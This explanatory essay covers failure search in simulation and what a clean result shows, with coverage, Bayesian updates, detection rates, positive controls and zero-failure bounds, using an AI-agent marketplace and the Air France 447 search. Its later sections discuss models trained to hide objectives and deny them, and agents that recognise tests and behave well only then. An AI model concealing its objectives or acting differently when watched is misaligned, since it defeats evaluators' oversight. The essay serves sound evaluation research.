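# When a failure search is thorough enough, and what finding nothing shows: coverage, stopping rules and bounds after zero failures

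## Searching for failures in simulation, and the question a clean result leaves

Failure search in simulation is a way to test a system before its release. Engineers build a computer model of the world the system will work in, run the system inside it many times under varied conditions, and look for runs that end badly. Much of the literature concerns aircraft and self-driving cars, where real-world tests can be too dangerous. Developers now also test groups of AI agents this way. These agents are programs, many of them running on large language models, that buy, sell and negotiate on people's behalf and affect one another in the process.

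When a search finds a failure, developers can use the record of it to start repairing the system, but when it finds none, they have to judge whether the system is safe. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2021) gives two grounds on which engineers deem a system safe: either nobody has found a failure "after adequate exploration" of possible disturbances, or the probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold. To apply these criteria, engineers have to decide how much exploration is adequate, or estimate the probability of failure when they have observed none.

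### A marketplace of 30 agents

In a hypothetical online marketplace, 30 AI agents buy and sell goods on credit. Each agent is one of four types. Cautious agents keep a cash reserve. Undercutters price just below the cheapest rival they can see. Lenders let almost anyone buy now and pay later. Imitators copy whichever agent earned the most the previous week. The team that built the marketplace fears a chain of defaults, because the agents owe each other money and one that defaults may leave its creditors unable to pay their own creditors.

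The *system under test* is whatever the team wants to clear for release. Here it is all 30 agents together, because a chain of defaults runs between agents and testing one alone would not reveal it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes tests at this level, in which testers set up a difficult scenario and watch how one agent's erratic behaviour spreads through the network. Everything outside the system is its environment, including customers, suppliers and bill due dates. A *disturbance* is anything in the environment that varies by chance and can push the system towards trouble, such as a week of weak demand or a late delivery. A *run* is one complete simulated episode, such as 90 days of trading.

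A *failure* is an outcome that the team has defined as unacceptable before the search begins. In this marketplace, a run fails if one missed payment sets off a chain of defaults by ten or more of the 30 agents. A team that chooses its threshold after seeing a chain of eleven defaults can always set it high enough to dismiss the episode as a market correction. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated market where 100 language-model agents trade for 30 days, defines six types of safety failure and checks for them in the platform's records of ownership, commitments and messages. Choosing test cases requires the same discipline. In one experiment in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a way of organising an agent's work was 3.75 percentage points ahead on the tasks used to select it, but the lead disappeared on new tasks.

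The *deployment distribution* gives the probability of each situation arising in real use. In the marketplace, a situation consists of each agent's type and the sequence of disturbances over the 90 days. Corso and colleagues hold the system fixed and vary only the disturbances. The operators of a marketplace cannot do that if users bring their own agents, so here the agents' types are drawn at random too. The *failure probability*, written p, is the chance that one run drawn from a stated distribution ends in failure.

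The word "stated" matters because a system has a separate failure probability for each distribution of situations. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated markets in which five firms, each run by a language model, sold the same good for 365 days. In some of these markets, the firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and many went bankrupt. When each customer compared three firms before buying, 87% of the firms running on Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, while none of those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. That zero rests on only three runs. When customers compared all five firms, the bankruptcy rate stayed above 65% for every model in the study, even when all five firms had instructions to keep their prices above cost.

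### Three questions a tester can ask

Here x stands for one complete situation and Pr(x) for its probability under the chosen distribution. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks, each of which answers a different question about the situations that end in failure.

- **Does a failure exist?** The tester looks for any x that ends in failure, however improbable. Engineers call this *falsification*, and one example settles it.
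- **Which failure is most likely?** The tester looks for the failing x with the largest Pr(x).
- **How probable is failure overall?** The tester wants p, which is the sum of Pr(x) over every failing x.

Whether any failure exists is often too easy a question. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that in many domains a tester can almost always reach a failure if its probability doesn't matter. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the test vehicle's lane so late that no driver, human or otherwise, could avoid the crash. An engineer learns little from that crash and far more from one that needs only slightly noisy sensors and an ordinary lane change, so testers look for the most likely failure.

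Ranking systems by their most likely failure can also give a different order from ranking them by their overall probability of failure. Suppose marketplace A has exactly one failing situation, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and marketplace B has 2,000, each with a probability of 1 in a million. The probabilities of B's failures add up to p = 2,000 × 0.000001 = 0.002, or one run in 500, so B fails twenty times as often as A. A tester who ranks the two by their most likely failure will still rank A as worse, because A's one failure is a hundred times as likely as any of B's.

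*Random testing* estimates the overall probability of failure. The team draws situations independently from a fixed distribution, runs each one, and counts the failures. Each run has the same chance p of failing, so the share of runs that fail is an estimate of p. Nearly all the runs cover ordinary situations, however, and Corso and colleagues note that random search can become inefficient or even intractable for finding failures when they are rare.

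*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure, using the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. Lee and colleagues set it up as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. At each time step, the program acts as an adversary by choosing a disturbance, and the simulator works out what happens next. The reward has three parts. Each disturbance adds the logarithm of its probability, so an unlikely disturbance lowers the total more than a likely one. A run that ends in failure receives a fixed bonus. A run that ends without failure receives a penalty equal to its "miss distance", a measure of how far it was from failing; in the marketplace this could be ten minus the number of agents in the longest chain of defaults. Because of this penalty, a run whose chain reached eight agents scores better than an equally probable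 run that stopped at two, although neither failed. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For example, two independent disturbances with probabilities 0.1 and 0.02 add −2.3 and −3.9, which sum to −6.2, the logarithm of 0.002, the probability that both occur. If the bonus is large enough, the program first learns to cause a failure and then searches for a more likely one. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions, to find the most likely routes to a near miss in the air. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sets out the same method for ships, with weather and sensor noise among the possible disturbances.

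Neither method requires knowing how the system works inside. The tester treats it as a *black box*, feeding in situations and observing outcomes. For AI agents, this is mostly a necessity. Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a small neural network from its weights, but Corso and colleagues judge that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for such proofs.

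### A thousand runs, one search and no failure

The marketplace team carries out 1,000 random runs and then one guided search by adaptive stress testing. Neither produces a chain of ten defaults. The team has a *null result*, a completed search that found no failure, and somebody has to report it to management in one sentence. Here are some candidates, ordered roughly from the most modest to the boldest.

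1. "We found no failure in 1,000 random runs and one guided search." This is a record of what happened, and it stays true however dangerous the marketplace is.
2. "The situations we tried are safe." This holds if a repeat of the same situation always gives the same outcome. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the team would have to fix that randomness or run each situation several times.
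3. "If there were a reasonably likely route to failure, our search would have found it." For this the team needs to know how good its search is at finding failures that do exist, and a search that found nothing is no help there.
4. "In our simulated marketplace, the failure probability is below such-and-such a figure." The 1,000 random runs do support a claim of this form, and the figure is called the zero-failure bound.
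5. "In the real marketplace, the failure probability is below such-and-such a figure." Now the simulated situations must also arise about as often as they will in real use, and the simulated agents must behave like the real ones.
6. "There are no failures."

The null result alone supports only a record of what was run and the fact that no failure was found. Any stronger claim depends on some further fact about the simulator, the search or the outside world. The team also can't strengthen its figure for the failure probability by adding the guided search's runs to the 1,000 random ones, because the search chose its runs based on earlier results, so they are not independent draws.

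People move down this list without noticing, so "we found none" in a test log becomes "it's safe" in a press release. Xu and colleagues rightly avoid this. After two studies that confirmed no advantage for any of the workflows they compared, they write that the studies "do not establish equivalence or safety".

### Dijkstra's remark

The best-known objection to drawing any conclusion from a clean test comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...". People usually quote this as a standalone maxim, but in the *Notes* it is a corollary of an argument about a piece of hardware.

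A computer at Dijkstra's university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore test only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope of showing convincingly that the circuit worked was to reason about its structure.

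The marketplace has even more cases to test. There are 4^30 ways to assign four types to 30 agents, which is 64 times the number of Dijkstra's multiplications, even before any customers arrive. A thousand random runs try at most a thousand of these assignments. A failure in one untried situation could make "There are no failures" false, so more sampling will not prove it. A marketplace that fails once in 10,000 runs will get through 1,000 random runs without a failure about nine times in ten. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on Dijkstra's remark, mentions two exceptions: a tester can prove a program correct by trying every input if the inputs are finite in number, and a test does show the absence of bugs for the inputs tested. Neither helps much here, because the marketplace has too many situations to try them all, and the second exception covers only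 the situations the team happened to try.

The remark is therefore a decisive objection to the strongest claim on the list, but not to the claims about failure probability, because a sample can be good evidence about a proportion. A pollster who interviews 1,000 randomly chosen voters and finds no supporters of a small party cannot conclude that the party has none, but can conclude that few voters support it. Likewise, if one run in a hundred ended in failure, a batch of 1,000 independent runs would contain no failures only about once in 23,000 batches. The team may not know that its marketplace never fails, but it has good reason to think that failures occur in fewer than one in a hundred runs in the simulator.

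Dijkstra wanted more than this because the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications over its whole life, and nobody knew in advance which ones, so it had to be right about all of them. A deployment distribution partly addresses that worry. If the team knows roughly how often each kind of situation will come up, it can accept a system that fails in some of them, provided those are rare enough. If it doesn't know, the system has to be right in every situation, as Dijkstra required, and testing cannot show that it is.

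On reflection, most teams would not want to defend the claim that there are no failures. If every customer stays away for 90 days, agents that trade on credit will default on one another whatever their types. The simulator can produce that situation, even though it did not occur in 1,000 random draws.

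## When failing to find a failure is evidence that there is none

Some failure of the marketplace is always possible, so the team does better to ask about failures likely enough to matter. Suppose the team takes "a failure exists" to mean that chains of ten or more defaults arise at least once in 10,000 runs. A search that finds no failure should then make the team think a failure less likely. How much less likely depends on π, the probability the team gave to a failure before it searched, and on the *detection rate*, d, the chance that the search finds a failure if one exists.

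### Revising a probability after a clean search

If 500 of 1,000 marketplaces have a failure (π = 0.5), a search with a detection rate of 0.9 finds it in 450 of those 500 and misses it in 50. The search also finds nothing in the 500 marketplaces without a failure, which brings the total with clean results to 550. Of those 550, 50 have a failure, which is 1 in 11, or about 0.09.

In general, a marketplace has a failure and still passes with probability π(1 − d), and it is sound with probability 1 − π. The two add up to 1 − πd, so the probability that a failure exists after a clean search is

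π(1 − d) / (1 − πd).

This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. A search with a detection rate of only 0.2 would miss 400 of the 500 failures, so the probability that a failure exists after the search finds none would be 400 in 900, or about 0.44. That is only slightly below the initial 0.5, although the test log would also contain the entry "no failure found".

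The arithmetic is simpler in odds, the probability that a failure exists divided by the probability that none does. A clean search multiplies the odds by 1 − d. If a team starts at π = 0.9, its odds are 9 to 1. A clean search with d = 0.9 lowers them to 0.9 to 1, a probability of 0.47, so even after a good search a failure is almost as likely as not.

The team can calculate d, the chance that a search finds the failure if it exists, for random testing but not for the guided search. The team's 1,000 random runs would catch a failure this rare only about one time in ten, so finding nothing lowers the probability that the failure exists from 0.5 to about 0.475.

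### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

Taken literally, this maxim is false. As long as d is above zero and the team isn't already certain, the probability of a failure after a clean search, π(1 − d) / (1 − πd), is at least slightly smaller than π. This also follows without the formula. Suppose the team starts at 0.5. Finding a failure would raise its probability to 1. If finding nothing left it at 0.5, then before running any tests the team could expect its probability to rise on average, so it should already have held the higher figure. With d = 0.9, the team has a 0.45 chance of ending at 1 and a 0.55 chance of ending at about 0.09, which average out at 0.5.

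The maxim is right about a search that could not have found the failure, such as a test of a single agent when the danger is a chain of defaults between agents. It is also a fair warning about weak searches, such as one that lowers the probability of a failure only from 0.5 to 0.44. But it doesn't help us decide whether a particular search was weak. Someone who quotes it against a clean result is disputing the search's detection rate, which can be very hard to know.

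### The search for Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France airliner flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people aboard. Investigators worked out that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. The aircraft's two flight recorders each had a beacon designed to emit sound underwater. Two ships listened for 31 days, until the batteries had probably run out, and heard nothing. Sonar searches of the seabed in 2009 and 2010 also failed. In July 2010, the French investigators asked a group of search analysts to map where the wreck was likely to be.

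In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) apply the update above to thousands of places at once. They scattered 75,000 points over the possible area, each representing one possible location of the wreck. For each point that an unsuccessful search had covered, they multiplied the point's weight by one minus that search's detection rate. They then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1.

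To get a detection rate for the beacon search, the analysts first estimated that the ships' sensors had at least a 0.9 chance of picking up a working beacon within 1,730 metres. Data from earlier crashes suggested that a single beacon survived with probability 0.8. The chance of hearing at least one of the two beacons was therefore 0.92 if they survived independently, and 0.72 if the crash either destroyed both or spared both. The analysts averaged these figures, counting the second three times as heavily as the first, and got 0.77, so every point that the ships had covered kept only 0.23 of its weight.

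The wreck lay at one of those points. The unsuccessful search had lowered the probability assigned to the right area, although the reasoning was sound and the estimates were reasonable. The analysts still had doubts about the beacons, so they drew a second map that assumed neither had worked. This map did not lower the probability of the points the beacon search had covered, and the wreck's true position fell in an area of high probability. The investigators later recovered one recorder with its beacon attached, and the beacon gave no signal when they connected it to a fully charged battery.

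Invented figures for two areas illustrate how much doubt about the beacons mattered. Area A, which the ships covered, starts with a probability of 0.6, and area B, which they did not cover, starts with 0.4. Silence from the beacons cuts A's weight to 0.6 × 0.23 = 0.138, and its probability to about 0.26. Sonar with a detection rate of 0.9 then searches B and finds nothing, which cuts B's weight to 0.04 and raises A's probability to 0.138 / 0.178, or about 0.78. If the analysts had known that the beacons were dead, A's probability would have been 0.6 / 0.64, or about 0.94.

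Finding no wreck in B is also evidence about the beacons. On the analysts' figures, the probability that both were dead rises from 0.16 at the outset to about 0.58 after the two unsuccessful searches, because dead beacons are the most likely explanation for the silence over A. Stone and colleagues write that it would have been better to compute a joint distribution for the wreck's location and the state of the beacons, so that every search revises both.

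The investigators planned the successful 2011 search from the first map and found the wreck after a week. That map was good enough because the figure of 0.23 left some weight on the area already covered. A detection rate of 1 would have set that weight to zero, and no later evidence could have raised it. A. H. Welsh's *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had believed it could not be in an area they had already covered. The listening equipment had a good detection rate, but the earlier search still missed the wreck. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) confirms that the ships covered the right place and would very probably have heard working beacons there.

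### Searches that also succeed against safe systems

The formula so far assumes that a search never reports a failure in a sound system, but real searches sometimes do. A guided search can force a sound marketplace into a very improbable failure, and an automated judge may misclassify a harmless episode as a failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, allows for this in an analysis of red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. The analysis compares two hypotheses, that a system's risk is elevated and that it is acceptable, and gives the search a separate success rate under each. Call these q₁ for elevated risk and q₀ for acceptable risk. A clean result multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

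(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀),

which statisticians call a *likelihood ratio*. Each further independent repetition that comes back clean multiplies the odds by the same ratio again. If q₀ is zero, the ratio is 1 − d, as before.

Kaur expresses the strength of the evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds, and calls the number of bits per trial the procedure's *discrimination*. Kaur chose the success rates below to show how the formula behaves and did not measure them on any real procedure.

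| Success against elevated risk (q₁) | Success against acceptable risk (q₀) | Clean campaigns | Odds of elevated risk divided by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 7.6 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 1 | 0 |

All three procedures break a dangerous system nine times in ten. One clean campaign at 0.9 against 0.1 is stronger evidence of safety than five at 0.9 against 0.85. When the two rates are equal, a clean result is no evidence either way, because the procedure finds nothing one time in ten on both kinds of system. Red teams that publish only their attack success rate are publishing q₁, which isn't enough to judge how much evidence a clean result provides.

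These figures also depend on what counts as one trial. For a fixed list of prompts, each prompt can be a trial if the prompts are roughly independent. In an adaptive campaign, where an expert sends a hundred probes and bases each one on the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, because if the expert started in an unpromising direction, most of the probes followed it. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Counting the probes separately at 0.9 against 0.85 would give about 58 bits, when the campaign provides only 0.58. Kaur calls this the most likely way to misuse the framework in the evaluator's favour. The marketplace team's guided search therefore counts as one trial, even though it simulated thousands of episodes.

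### How much evidence a release needs

Kaur derives the standard for release from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous system divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one for no reason. Releasing is the better bet when the probability of elevated risk times the cost of a bad release is no greater than the probability of acceptable risk times the cost of a needless delay. Rearranged, this means that the odds of elevated risk must be no higher than 1/L. The odds after testing are the prior odds, O, times the likelihood ratio, so the likelihood ratio from all the clean results together must be no higher than

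τ = 1 / (L × O).

If a bad release costs a hundred times as much as a needless delay, and the team starts at even odds that a failure exists, clean results have to bring the likelihood ratio down to τ = 0.01. If each campaign reports a failure with probability 0.9 when one exists and 0.1 when none does, two clean campaigns give a ratio of 1/81, which is slightly too high, so the team needs three. If the probability of a false report were 0.85 instead of 0.1, it would need twelve. A team that starts at odds of 9 to 1 in favor of a failure has to reach 1/900, which takes four clean campaigns with the lower false-report rate. Kaur applies the same reasoning to eight published test suites, where the answer depends on how rare the failures are.

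The rule does not settle who chooses L. A marketplace operator that loses a few fees when a chain of defaults occurs will pick a smaller value than the traders who lose their stock. But anyone who applies the rule must state L, which a claim such as "we tested extensively" leaves out.

### Measuring the detection rate

To measure d, the team must try the search on a system with a known failure, called a *positive control*. It could copy the marketplace and loosen the lenders' credit limits until a long series of random runs confirmed that chains of ten defaults had become common enough to count. It would then give the copy to searchers who don't know what it contains. The team needs to repeat this with many different copies, because even 20 leave d uncertain. If the searchers find the failure in 18 of 20, the best estimate of d is 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68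 to 0.99. If d is at the lower end, a team that started with a probability of 0.5 that the failure exists would still put it at 0.24 after finding nothing, instead of 0.09. Kaur adds that q₀ is harder to measure than q₁, because it requires systems that somebody already has good grounds to call acceptable. Kaur also writes that laboratories routinely build positive controls, but almost none report how often their procedures succeed against them.

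For decades, software engineers have planted faults in programs and counted how many their tests catch. A tool usually makes these faults through small edits, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and engineers call each altered copy a *mutant*. Andrews (2005) compared planted faults with real ones in several programs and concluded that mutants resemble real faults, while faults planted by hand seem harder to detect. Hand-planted faults can therefore make a set of tests look worse than it is, as *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) notes.

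*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) found that tests which catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults, independently of code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute. According to *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020), the same study found that 73% of real faults were coupled to mutants, meaning roughly that tests which catch the mutants also catch the real fault. A detection rate from mutants is weak evidence about whether tests would catch the other 27%. Critics also object that a typical mutant has one edit, while many real faults need repairs in several places.

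AI researchers plant failures by training a model to misbehave. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded (recounted in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a detection rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99, and a team that has learnt the hidden objective can't be tested on it again.

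Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an automated investigator, a language model that can repeat the exercise as often as needed. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained them not to confess. The investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what was wrong. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts.

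That average combines very different rates for different behaviours. Some of the models withheld information when a user might harm animals, and the investigator identified this in 60 of 64 attempts. Others deferred to users who were plainly wrong, which it identified in only 17 of 64. If an unsuccessful attempt counts as a clean result, that result would lower a developer's probability that a model has the behaviour from 0.5 to about 0.06 in the first case, but only to about 0.42 in the second. When the investigator could also read transcripts from Petri, a program that probes models with ready-made scenarios, it found the deference to users in 41 attempts but the concern for animals in only 37. Detection rates for an auditing method are therefore specific to the kind of failure.

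Even the higher figures may overstate the investigator's ability. Every model had something to find, and the investigator had to offer ten guesses each time, so the experiment has no counterpart to q₀. False alarms did occur. One tool altered models' internal activity to push them towards honesty, and those models often reported misalignment that they did not have.

### Whether planted failures stand in for natural ones

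A detection rate measured on planted failures is too high if those failures are easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that this may be true of their models, because narrow training on one behaviour can leave unusually clear traces. The investigator's success also varied widely with how the models were trained. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group, which had learnt their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest group, which had learnt from example conversations and had tougher training against confessing, it succeeded in 22.2%.

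Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection more directly. They trained small language models to show harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any discussion of military matters. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that it appeared about equally often in each version. Techniques that read a model's internal activity still found the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had blended it into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise. It was generally much harder still to find in models that had learnt it by imitating another model's answers. These experiments tested tools that look inside a model, so their numbers do not apply to a black-box search of a marketplace, but they are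 good reason not to trust a detection rate from only one method of planting.

A control can also mislead if planting the behaviour damaged the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model organism should stay about as capable as the original, because a model that has lost its general ability is a poor guide to capable models with ordinary training. According to the paper's tally of earlier work, Marks and colleagues reported only how often the planted behaviour appeared in their experiment.

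The method is still usable despite this objection. In the software evidence, some hand-planted faults were harder to find than real ones, so the bias can also run the other way. A team can plant failures in several ways and use the lowest detection rate it gets. If that rate is 0.222, a team that started with a 0.5 probability that a failure exists can only lower it to about 0.44 after finding nothing. The team can also add real failures from earlier versions of its own system, though there will be fewer of them and the search may since have improved at finding that kind.

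### Agents that recognise a test

The harder problem is an agent that behaves well because it has recognised a test. Kaur points out that the detection rate from a positive control then overstates how well the search can detect the real target. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check in which the developer measured how often its model remarked that it was in a test, both during safety tests and in an evaluation based on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. A much higher rate in the safety tests would be a reason to distrust clean results there. A low rate is a weaker reason to trust them, because the measure misses any suspicion the model does not state.

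The team can include this possibility in its calculation, as the analysts could have done with the beacons. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 to a sound marketplace, 0.4 to a failure that the search would find nine times in ten, and 0.1 to a failure that never appears in simulation because the agents recognise the simulation and trade more carefully there. If the search finds nothing, the weights become 0.5, 0.04 and 0.1. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give a 0.22 probability of a failure, compared with 0.09 from the simple formula. The probability of the concealed failure rises from 0.10 to 0.16, just as silence and an empty seabed raised the probability that the beacons were dead.

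Repeating the search barely helps. A second clean result lowers the probability of a failure to 0.17, but further repetitions cannot lower it below that because they cannot detect the concealed failure. Kaur argues more generally that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it suspects a test, that strategy limits what all the tests together can reveal.

Even mediocre evidence of a different kind is more useful than a repeat of the same search. Suppose the team studies the same agents in a small live market with real money, and that this study would expose either sort of failure only half the time. If the study also finds nothing, the probability of a failure falls from 0.22 to 0.12, well below what repeating the much stronger search could achieve. Similarly, searchers found the wreck of Air France 447 in water that the listening ships had already covered, after returning with equipment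 that did not need a working beacon.

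## Upper bounds on failure probability after zero failures

The marketplace team can calculate how likely it would be to see no failures in its 1,000 random runs at any failure probability p, and then rule out the values of p that make this result very unlikely. It therefore doesn't need a positive control for these runs.

A single run ends without failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all do so with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The team chooses a small number α, usually 0.05, and solves for the p at which a clean record has exactly that chance:

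(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

After n clean runs, the *zero-failure bound* at confidence 1 − α is 1 − α^(1/n). At 95% confidence, α is 0.05, so if the failure probability p were above the bound, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. For 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.00299, or about one failure in 334 runs.

The upper limit can be estimated in one's head. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = α gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln α. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and at 95% confidence ln α is ln 0.05, or −2.996, so p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and its standard reference is Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995)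 recommended the rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 operations. A surgeon with 60 operations and no deaths gets an upper limit of 3/60, or 5%, where the exact figure is 4.9%. With only ten operations, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula 26%, so the rule is cautious because it overstates the limit. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Clean runs | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|
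| 299 | 0.997% | 1.53% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.459% |
| 4,603 | 0.065% | 0.100% |

The first column includes 299 and 4,603 because they are thresholds. It takes at least 299 runs without a failure to bring the 95% bound below 1%, and at least 4,603 to bring the 99% bound below 0.1%. Halving a bound takes about twice as many runs.

A bound of 0.3% can still be too high for an operator who opens many marketplaces. If 100 separate marketplaces each had a 0.3% probability of failure, the chance that at least one would have a chain of ten defaults in its first 90 days would be 26%.

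### What 95 percent confidence means

The 95% confidence level means that if the failure probability were above the bound, a batch of 1,000 runs would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the failure probability has a 95% chance of being below the bound, although even specialists write this. For example, Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, glosses 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true.

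Suppose a regulator tests 100 marketplaces from careless developers, giving each 1,000 runs. Ninety of them fail in 0.3% of runs, just above the 95% bound, and the other ten almost never fail. On average, about 4.5 of the ninety bad marketplaces show no failures, as do all ten good ones, so roughly 31% of the marketplaces with no observed failures have a failure probability above the bound. A regulator who took 95% confidence to mean a 95% chance that such a marketplace is below the bound would have expected 5%. The 31% is consistent with the 95% confidence level, because only about one bad marketplace in twenty passed, but nine in ten marketplaces were bad before testing.

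### Bounds that start from a prior

To calculate a probability distribution for p after testing, the team has to start with one from before testing. The simplest choice is a *uniform prior*, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule then multiplies the weight of each value by (1 − p)^n, the chance of n clean runs at that value. The share of the remaining weight above a bound b is (1 − b)^(n + 1), and setting that to 0.05 gives b = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is the earlier formula with n + 1 clean runs instead of n.

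Someone who misreads the confidence statement therefore gets almost exactly the right number if they hold a uniform prior, but hardly anyone does. A uniform prior gives even odds that the marketplace collapses in more than half of its runs, and a team with a working prototype already knows that collapse is less likely than that. Other priors are also intended to be neutral, and they can give different bounds. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and near 1, gives a 95% bound of about 0.19% after the same 1,000 clean runs, compared with 0.30% for the uniform prior.

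*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that so-called noninformative priors can give conflicting advice, and that choosing upper bounds out of caution may backfire in later calculations. Suppose the operator already runs an older marketplace that fails in 0.2% of runs and is deciding whether to replace it. If the operator compares that rate with the new marketplace's upper bound of 0.3%, it keeps the old one. But under a uniform prior, the new marketplace's expected failure probability is 1/(n + 2), about 0.1%, so by using the upper bound the operator has kept the system that probably fails more often.

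Adding bounds together causes a similar problem. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining probabilities taken from the rule of three compounds their pessimism. If a team watches for ten kinds of failure and sees none in 1,000 runs, each kind has a bound of 0.3%, and the ten bounds sum to 3%. But the same runs contain no failure of any kind, so the bound on the probability of any of the ten is still 0.3%.

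### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) objects to asking engineers for a full prior. They can often defend one statement about a system, such as "we are 80% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand uses", but rarely a full prior. Whatever they add to complete the prior is an unjustified assumption, and after zero failures the result depends heavily on it.

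In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a prior belief they can defend. Before testing, they give their confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Infinitely many prior distributions are consistent with that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the required bound b after testing, and reports that confidence.

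With a clean record, the worst prior has only two points. It puts the whole of θ at ε itself, because among systems that meet the goal, one that only just meets it is the least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the rest just above b, because among systems that miss the required bound, one that only just misses it is the most likely to slip through. The confidence that p is within b after n clean runs is therefore

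θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Suppose the marketplace team wants 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.3%, and its engineering goal is one failure in 10,000 runs. The number of failure-free runs it needs depends on how confident it was before testing that it had met that goal.

| Confidence in the goal before testing (θ) | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,771 |
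| 50% | 1,014 |
| 90% | 258 |
| Classical bound, no prior | 998 |

The method can therefore require fewer runs than the classical bound, or many more. It can never support a bound below ε, however many runs the team completes without a failure, because the only prior statement gave no reason to believe that the failure probability is lower than that.

θ is hard to estimate. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that later turned out to be free of the fault. Builders of nuclear safety equipment have such records, but a team releasing a new kind of agent marketplace has very few earlier systems to count. The team also has a stake in the result, so it would be wise to report the result for a low θ as well as for its own estimate.

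Some software is simple enough that it may contain no faults, and then there is no floor on the bound that testing can support. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) considers a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% confident is fault-free (ε = 0). If its tests are independent, 95% confidence in a bound of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 21,000 clean demands, compared with 29,956 under the classical calculation. If the assessor were 70% confident only that the system met a goal of one failure in 100,000, the figure would be about 23,300. For a bound of one in a million, 70% confidence that the system is fault-free leads to a requirement of about 2.1 million clean demands, but with 70% confidence only in the one-in-100,000 goal, no amount of testing is enough. The marketplace team can't assume ε = 0, because some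 failure of the marketplace is always possible.

### Eight AI test suites

Kaur applied the classical bound to eight published suites of test prompts for language models to find what zero harmful answers on each would establish. The calculation uses only the size of each suite and an assumed true rate of harmful answers to work out how often a model with that rate would complete the suite without giving one.

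| True rate of harmful answers | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% |
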